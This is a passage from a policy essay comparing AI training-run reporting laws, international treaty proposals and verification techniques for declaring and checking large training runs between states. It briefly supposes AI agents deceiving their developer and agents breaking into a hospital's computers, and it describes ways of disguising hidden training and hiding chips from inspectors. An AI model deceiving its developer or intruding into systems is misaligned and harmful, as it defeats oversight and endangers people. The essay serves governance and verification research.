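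A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Because the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, it would probably have met the narrow definition of such an incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

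SB 53 has no general exemption for military work. If a company supplied a frontier model only to the Department of Defense, the department would seem to count as a third party, so the company would have to publish a report. However, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. Lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and developers may remove details from their reports to protect national security. A secrecy clause in the department's contract would probably be enough to keep such a model secret.

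California may change its trigger. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

### New York's statement before development

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions, including the threshold and the meaning of "deploy". It also requires the same public report at release and the same summaries on internal use every three months. A company that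 wants a different schedule for the summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from when it concludes that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

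New York also has a duty that begins before training. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The duty applies early, like the nuclear rule that makes a state report its decision to build a plant, but the statement covers no particular model. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other reported details change.

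A company could therefore train three models in that time without mentioning any of them in its statement. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could later require notice of training runs without passing a new law.

The act does not cover government projects because it applies only to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A contractor that trains a model for the armed forces still counts as a person, and New York, unlike California, has no clause that gives federal contracts priority over its rules. Federal law might still override those rules. The act also exempts universities in New York when they do academic research.

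### One training run under all four rules

An example shows how far apart these triggers are. Suppose the American order and its proposed rule had survived. On 1 September 2026, a large company reserves the chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to begin in January 2027. Its staff start using the model in July, and the company sells access to it in America and Europe in October.

The EU's deadline comes first, on 15 September 2026, because the company already knows the model will pass the threshold. The notice to Commerce is due on 15 October because it covers plans up to mid-April. If the company develops the model partly in New York, it needs a disclosure statement there from 1 January, but the statement doesn't mention the model. California and New York might learn something from the summaries on internal use after July. The public reports are due on the day of release in October 2027,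 about 13 months after the decision.

Without the revoked order, and if the company sold nothing in Europe, no public authority would be entitled to notice of the planned run. Officials in the two states might read about risks from internal use in the second half of 2027. Everyone else would find out about the model when the company released it, and might never find out if the company didn't.

### Voluntary steps before release

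When the federal government returned to the question in 2026, it made compliance voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as power grid operators. Agencies are to run classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide from the results whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order doesn't use a compute threshold. Agencies had until 1 August to set up the process.

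A developer can't predict the result of such a test before training, so the process belongs at the end of development. The military is involved because the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense help design the tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join. However, the government has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

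Governments already have access to some models before release. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic let the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examine major models before they are released to the public. These agreements don't require anyone to publish the results. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, before release and with some safeguards switched off.

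Other proposals would bring outsiders in earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see a model during training, months before a report on its release. But when the two companies made these promises, no law required them to follow through.

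OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next step. If a developer had to make one partway through a run, the report would come during training rather than before or after it. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August 2026, which shows that a run can wait. However, OpenAI itself decided when to resume, and a binding rule would change that.

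### Treaty proposals

The proposals for agreements between states are stricter and would apply earlier, partly because several of them start from a ban. The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would divide training runs into three groups:

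- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval before the run and has to accept monitoring during it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and owes no report.

The agreement's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit a new run of that size. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also want governments to act before training, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

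For a run in the middle group, the developer declares the run before training, in the request for approval. During training, inspectors check that the developer uses only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm could indicate forbidden research. Monitoring of the chips continues afterwards so that inspectors can tell whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. According to its designers' summary, the agreement requires no separate declaration when a finished model enters service.

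Hardware would have to be declared whatever it is used for. Governments would locate existing chips through mandatory reports, sales records, electricity use and spies, and would ban keeping any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many companies and universities that have never trained a leading model.

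Scher and colleagues describe no exception for military or classified computing. They assume that each side will suspect the other of running a secret project, and the agreement supports American and Chinese intelligence agencies in looking for one. Hiding a military data centre with 100 H100s would itself violate the agreement, just as hiding an enrichment plant violates the modified Code 3.1.

The paper acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that neither Washington nor Beijing currently wants such an agreement. Armed forces would have particular reason to object to inspections, because their computers hold much more than AI models. The plan therefore begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds the limits later. Those first steps would resemble the Vienna Document much more than the final agreement.

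An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It draws on principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would affect classified programmes quite differently. The chemical convention applies the same ban to every member, whereas the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons. A compute cap modelled on the nuclear treaty could exempt the leading AI powers' military projects, though other countries would have little reason to welcome that.

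Scholefield, Martin and Barten suggest lighter duties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could train models above a compute threshold under close oversight, but they would have to identify themselves before crossing the threshold. Audits would continue through development and cover the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

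Companies would find this easier to accept than a ban. But safety institutes are mostly civilian bodies that examine what companies choose to show them. A defence ministry could refuse them access to a classified project, and the other members would then have to decide whether to accept an agreement that covered only civilian work.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Before and during training | At release or afterwards | Who receives the report | Military work |
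|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Serious incidents, without undue delay | European Commission | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked), with its proposed rule | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological data | Quarterly notice of runs planned for the next six months | Results of safety tests | Department of Commerce, in confidence | No exception for contractors; separate memorandum for government systems |
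| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No notice of a run; summaries on internal use every three months | Public report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | No general exemption, but yields to conflicting federal contracts |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Statement about the company before it develops a model; summaries on internal use every three months | Public report by the day of release; incidents within 72 hours | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Government bodies excluded |
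| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified test of hacking ability | Nothing | Up to 30 days' access before wider release | Federal agencies | Military agencies help to run the tests |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Approval from 10²²; ban above 10²⁴ | Approval before the run, then monitoring | Continued monitoring of chips | The coalition's authorities | No exception |
| Proposal by Scholefield, Martin and Barten | A compute threshold | Audits during development | Possible pause if risks are unacceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | Depends on whether ministries admit civilian auditors |

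### From company reports to declarations between states

The laws on companies provide some evidence for anyone who wants governments to report training runs to each other. The EU's rule and the American survey suggest that an early trigger is at least practical. The survey also suggests that companies can describe their plans to officials in confidence, although it ran for only one round.

These domestic rules are poor evidence that rival states would report honestly, because they are backed by powers that no state has over another state's army. The law behind the American survey let the government inspect a company's records and premises and question its staff under oath. California can fine a company that publishes a misleading statement, and it protects employees who report dangers.

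The recipient's interests also differ. The Commerce Department wanted American developers to succeed, so a company could describe its plans with little risk. The risk behind Coe and Vaynman's security requirement hardly arises when a company reports to its own government, but it would if the report went to a rival.

The EU is a partial exception. American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe have to notify a foreign authority, the European Commission, and the notice can be due while they are still planning the training run. The Commission may now have a stronger right to be told about a planned American training run than the American government does. Companies accept this because they want European customers, but a secret military project would not have that incentive.

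Washington's lack of information would be a problem for any treaty. A government knew how many missiles it had ordered, but private companies decide on most of the largest AI training runs, and a state can't declare a run it hasn't heard about. The Additional Protocol deals with a similar difficulty by asking governments to make every reasonable effort to report private nuclear research. For AI, a government would probably need its own rule requiring companies to report planned training before it could promise declarations to other states. It already knows about its own military projects, but it would still have to decide how much to tell a rival about them.

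## Should AI declarations cover training runs or only deployed models?

Once a government can find out about large training runs in its own country, it has to decide what to tell a rival and when. It could report a run before the computation starts or wait until its armed forces receive the finished model. Those two points may be only weeks apart for an AI model, compared with years between the equivalent points for a tank. Some powerful models never reach a military unit.

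Here a deployed or fielded model means one that armed forces have received for operational use, so internal deployment does not count.

### Three models under two rules

Suppose a state begins work on three models on 1 March 2028.

- Model A uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A classified laboratory does research with it, and no military unit ever receives it.
- Model B uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The army fields it seven months later, on 1 October.
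- Model C starts as a public model that anyone can download. Army engineers train it further on pictures of military vehicles, using 10²³ FLOP, and field it in drones after three weeks, on 22 March.

A deployment rule requires the state to declare each model within 30 days of fielding it. A training rule requires the state to give 30 days' notice of any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The training rule counts only the state's own computation, so it excludes the computation used to train the public model on which Model C is based.

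| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rule | No report | Report by 31 October | Report by 21 April |
| Training rule | Notice by 31 January | Notice by 31 January | No report |
| Both rules | Notice by 31 January | Notice by 31 January and report by 31 October | Report by 21 April |

Other states never learn about the largest of the three models under the deployment rule, or about Model C under the training rule, although Model C may be the one their soldiers encounter first. The two rules together cover all three models.

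Even then, neither rule would require a report if the laboratory adapted another public model with 10²³ FLOP to search for weaknesses in foreign power grids and kept it in-house. The table also applies only if the state reports honestly, which its rivals won't take for granted.

### The case for reporting training runs

Model A is the best reason to have a training rule, and a similar model already exists. In early 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, the company reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If a defence laboratory had such a model and used it only for research, a deployment rule would never require the state to declare it.

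Model A is more like a weapon in storage than a prototype in how quickly it could be put to use, since the laboratory could copy it to the country's main headquarters in a day or so. This weakens one possible defense of the deployment rule, which is that most agreements leave research alone. The CFE Treaty, for example, exempted research tanks from its ceilings, but a few dozen research tanks couldn't decide a war, and building an army's worth of them would have taken a factory and several years.

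The training rule also gives other states nine more months of warning about Model B. Those months matter more than they would for a tank because a model can be copied quickly. When a state reports its first new tanks, it still needs years to build the rest, so even a late report comes near the start of the build-up. Model B, however, could reach every unit with suitable computers in its first week.

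It is less clear how other states could use the warning. They would learn from the notice that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP starts on 1 March, but not whether the model will be used to schedule trains or choose targets. The declaring state may not know yet either, because a general-purpose model can do both. A nervous rival might assume the purpose is military and start a larger run of its own. This is a serious objection to a bare notice, but a weaker one if the rival may ask questions, as states can about budgets under the Vienna Document, because eight months before fielding is long enough for several rounds of letters.

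Like Scher and colleagues, Shavit (2023) wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists and others can copy it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, he suggests that competitors could report large training runs to each other as a confidence-building measure.

Training compute is only a proxy for danger, though. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules that specifically ban dangerous AI, but they consider this unworkable while the dangers are so poorly understood, so they settle for monitoring large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shorter version, *Summary* (2026), calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but a useful one because the most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale.

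A training rule would also produce fewer reports. A state with ten runs a year above 10²⁵ FLOP would send ten reports. If its forces used 40 models and updated each one monthly, a deployment rule that covered every update would require 480 reports a year.

This advantage may not last. As computing gets cheaper, more runs will pass a fixed threshold each year. A state could also stay below the threshold by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit, who describes a developer doing this, would expose it by making every run start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce from a short code. But developers often have good reasons to continue from an earlier model, so it would probably be more practical to count all the computation the state has used on a model and its predecessors.

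### The case for waiting until deployment

Miotto comes closest to arguing for the deployment rule, since he wants states to demonstrate AI-equipped weapons once they deploy them. A state that reports at that stage can tell its neighbours what the model is for, which is probably what they most want to know. By October, for example, the state knows that its army uses Model B to plan artillery fire, but in January it could truthfully have said only that it was about to train a general-purpose model.

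The state could still describe the model vaguely, for instance as "decision support". It could also delay the report by keeping Model B on trial for two years while officers used it every day. States could close this loophole by requiring a report when a model first supports a real operation, whatever the army calls that use.

Small models are a stronger argument for the deployment rule. Shavit concedes that small models and adapted large ones can cause serious harm, and gives the example of image-recognition software for terrorists' drones. The problem will probably grow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computation that dangerous abilities require, so a threshold would have to keep falling to cover the same abilities.

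Supporters of a training rule could add a lower threshold for further training of an existing model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already has such a limit at 10²³ FLOP, exactly the amount Model C uses. Or supporters could count the computation used to train the public model. If that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Model C would count as 5.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the state would have to give notice. But then any office that spent an afternoon adapting the same public model would also have to report it. A deployment rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much computation a model took.

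The need for secrecy does not clearly favour the deployment rule. A training notice reveals a date and a rough size, which a rival may partly know from the size of the data centre. A deployment report can reveal how an army works, including which headquarters would be in trouble if the software failed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival may therefore gain less wartime advantage from a training notice.

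To confirm a notice that Model A took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, inspectors would need access to the laboratory's chips and perhaps some way of testing its code and data. Verifying compliance with a training rule could therefore be harder than complying with it, and whether states would accept such a rule depends a good deal on how much easier engineers can make verification.

### How inspectors could check a declared run

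*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the state described its declared computing accurately, and confirming that it did no undeclared computing. Shavit's 2023 proposal, an early detailed design for doing both, had three parts.

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could start by registering each chip as it leaves the factory and tracking it to its owner. Inspectors would then know how many chips a state has and could examine a random sample.

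Each chip would also keep a record of its work. At random moments, its built-in software would briefly pause the chip, save the part of the model in its memory and compute a digital fingerprint of what it saved. The owner couldn't prepare a fake because it wouldn't know when the next pause would come. The saved part contains at least millions of numbers, so it is practically impossible for a different run to match it by chance.

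Finally, the state would keep a full record of each run, including the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints. If inspectors found a snapshot on a chip, the state would have to produce the record of the run that led to it. Inspectors would then choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training from the earlier one to see whether it produced the later one. They would do this on a small group of computers that both sides trusted, with no outside connection, so that the state's data didn't leak.

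The sample of chips can be surprisingly small. Suppose the state owns a million Nvidia H100s and trains Model B on 100,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their top speed, this takes about 29 days. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, so about 94 per cent of the chips in the run would hold at least one. A chip picked at random from the million then has a 9.4 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run, and the chance that *n* such chips all miss it is

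(1 − 0.094)ⁿ

With 24 chips, this falls below 10 per cent. For Model C, which might use 400 chips for a week, inspectors would need a sample of more than 11,000 chips to do as well.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had at the time, could catch training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. He assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. More chips would require more inspections.

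Shavit acknowledged that his design left problems unsolved. Repeating a training run on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the checkpoints never match exactly, and someone might pass off cheating as part of that difference or fabricate a record that fits a snapshot. Owners also already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his design needed.

### What engineers have built since

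In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the small differences, at least for a small model. These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and different chips add numbers in different orders. The researchers made all their hardware use the same order and the same rounding, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about a month. They published all the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step, even on a home computer, and get exactly the same numbers.

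The method made training take about five times as much chip time as usual. At that rate, training Model B would occupy its 100,000 chips for almost five of the seven months before fielding. OPEN-1B was also much smaller, at roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or about 1/25,000 of Model B.

A classified laboratory couldn't publish its data either, or ask the public for help. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until the whole run is covered, because a few secretly added examples can plant a back door in a model. A declaration of how much computation a run used is easier to check. If a state understated its computation tenfold, most of the real training would be missing from its record, and a few random checks would probably find a false step.

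*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that requires less computing. After every update to the model, the software computes a short fingerprint and adds it to a chain of records, so changing one entry invalidates all later ones. It also repeats a few randomly chosen updates to check them. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19 per cent longer. If the same percentage applied at Model B's scale, its training would take an extra five or six days.

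The developer can also keep its training method private. If it used undeclared data, the person checking learns that it did so but not what the data were. But the practical version relies on a small disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its results or reverse-engineer it. That may be reasonable for their intended use, scientists checking each other's papers, but a government with a good hacking unit would attack that program first.

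Inspectors also need to know whether a chip is training a model, because the same chips can run finished models. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Their program used nine readings that a chip already provides, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, and did not access the model or the data.

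They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training, such as making it look like cryptocurrency mining, and retraining the program to spot them. Its accuracy against the hardest disguises it hadn't seen before was between 43 and 87 per cent. It also raised a false alarm for about 3 per cent of permitted jobs, so a data centre with 10,000 of them could expect about 300. The method works only if the owner can't tamper with the readings, which would require special hardware protection. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time.

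Companies have also begun to build verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which taps the network traffic on one rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an obvious interest in promoting the field, but the field needs independent attackers like this team.

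These projects are a long way from a treaty. According to the AViD workshop, which brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, proving which model is running looks feasible with current methods, but proving claims about training still needs research. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three technical and three based on people. They expect that states could evade the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

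### Checking a model after the army fields it

An AI model may become harder to check once it enters service, whereas a tank becomes easier. The state trains Model B on 100,000 chips, which draw about 100 megawatts in one place for a month. The trained model is a file that the army can keep on hundreds of computers. Model C's drones look the same as they did before they received the new software.

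Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider weapons the harder case. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They call the prospects for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and still "limited" after the same effort. Weapons move around, and armed forces don't want foreigners to examine their software. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, but it would be hard to start with drones.

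Some fielded models run in data centres, where they are easier to check. If a headquarters runs Model B in one, inspectors might confirm from its fingerprint that it is the model the state declared, but they would still not know what the officers do with its answers. Model C runs on a drone, so inspectors would have to read the drone's memory, and the army could load the declared version the day before they arrived.

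War can supply evidence that inspections don't. A crashed drone may still contain its chips, and perhaps its model, much as debris in Ukraine gave new information about the 9M729 missile. But the other side gets this evidence only after it has faced the weapon in combat.

### What hidden sites would defeat

All these ways of checking a run depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) therefore treats unauthorised data centres as a separate violation from unauthorised training. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

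Data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, have large cooling equipment that makes them reliably detectable by satellite. One program for recognising them in satellite images found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. The times in this table assume the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might notice | Model C (10²³ FLOP) | A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Model A (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
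|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power supply and cooling plant, hard to conceal | 42 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unless the state disguises them | 7 hours | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital | 3 days | 9.5 months | 24 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 1 month | 8 years | 240 years |

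A state with one well-disguised site of 10,000 chips could break the training rule every month with runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but Model A would be out of date before the site could finish training it. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models, though a small hidden site can reach it quickly. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would need more than nine months for each violation.

Chip records could narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI has identified the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times as many as the state uses for Model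 B.

MIRI recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, because many data centres don't train AI and only a few companies make the chips. This should work well for new chips but doesn't help much with chips bought before the agreement began.

A state could also spread its chips across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem, and Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that training this way will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. On that assumption, fifty sites with 200 chips each would be nearly as effective as one site with 10,000, and none would need a cooling tower. They would, however, need more staff and landlords, any of whom might reveal the operation.

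Chips could also be hidden in more unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal them there, though it isn't clear that anyone could put enough chips on the seabed to train a leading model.

Under a deployment rule, a state must declare any model its army fields, even one trained in secret at a site no one has found. But a state that hid 10,000 chips to train a model would probably not declare it.

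### Counting runs without describing them

The simplest compromise is a yearly count of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, without names, purposes or locations. In December 2028 the state would report "two", counting Models A and B. The CFE Treaty's yearly total of research tanks is a direct precedent, and governments could accept it because it revealed so little.

An AI count would have the same weakness. Other states couldn't tell whether a rise from two runs to five meant a new weapons programme or four failed attempts at the same model. Counting runs separately for each power of ten in training compute would not distinguish Models A and B, because both fall between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The count would also arrive two months after the army had fielded Model B. States could avoid this delay by counting the runs they planned for the coming year, as they do with new weapons under the Vienna Document,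 but plans for AI change faster than plans for tanks.

### Disclosing later

A state could instead describe each large training run a year after it ends. Arms control has several precedents for delayed reporting. Under New START, a state could share data from a missile test as late as 16 months afterwards, and reports under the biological and chemical weapons conventions cover past programmes as far back as 1946.

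With a delay of a year, other states would read about Model B at the end of March 2029, almost six months after its fielding, and about Model A that May. The descriptions would be useless as a warning but may still be worth having, because AI methods go out of date quickly and disclosing a year-old description would harm the state less than disclosing a fresh one. The descriptions would also make lying riskier. A state that left Model A out of its count for 2028 would have to leave it out of its descriptions in 2029 as well, or expose the earlier omission.

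### Sealing the records

Shavit's design suggests a more ambitious compromise. When a run ends, the state gives other states a digital fingerprint of the complete training record and keeps the record itself. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents but would expose any later change to them. If another state later challenges the declaration, both sides load the record into a trusted computer, which checks it and reports only whether the run was as declared.

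A seal doesn't prove that the record was true when it was sealed, so inspectors would still have to repeat parts of the training. The two sides would also need to build a computer that both trusted. And a state could refuse to open the record. Shavit compares this to refusing a financial audit, which suggests guilt, but Iraq in the 1990s showed that a state can obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide.

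Arms control has a discouraging precedent for opening sites on demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of another's territory, but no party did so in the convention's first 25 years. Digital records that stay sealed until a challenge are untested between rival states.

A state might find it easier to bring a challenge over an AI incident than over a vague suspicion. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a new direct channel through which the two countries can warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents, not a comprehensive agreement. One of them, Paul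 Triolo, pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

Suppose agents built on Model A broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Under the incident channel, the state would explain what had happened. With a sealed record, it could also prove that it had declared the training run honestly, without handing over the model. Governments might accept this arrangement more readily than routine inspections because they would expect to need it only rarely.

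### Adding detail at each stage

The state could also begin with a very short notice and add to it as the model gets closer to use. START I worked roughly like this, with reports on a missile's first prototype, its flight tests and finally an exhibition. Under the modified Code 3.1, states also provide more information as a nuclear plant moves from decision to construction.

| Stage | What the state reports | Model A | Model B | Model C |
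|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large run | Start date and rough size | By 31 January 2028 | By 31 January 2028 | Nothing |
| After the run | Actual computation and a sealed record | June 2028 | April 2028 | Nothing |
| After fielding | Name, general purpose and which service uses it | Never | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| Within a year of fielding | A demonstration | Never | By October 2029 | By March 2029 |

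This option combines the training and deployment rules, so it covers all three models, and it requires the most detail when the model is hardest to keep secret. The separate steps have precedents, but nobody has tried them on a system that goes from first notice to fielding in eight months. Diplomats might still be discussing the first notice about Model B when the army began using it.

Model A is harder to fit in because it would remain at the second stage indefinitely, even though a rival would probably worry about it most. States could require a fuller description after two years, whether or not anyone had fielded the model. The state that held Model A could also report that it had retired the model, as the owner of an abandoned missile did under START I, but it couldn't prove that it had kept no copy.
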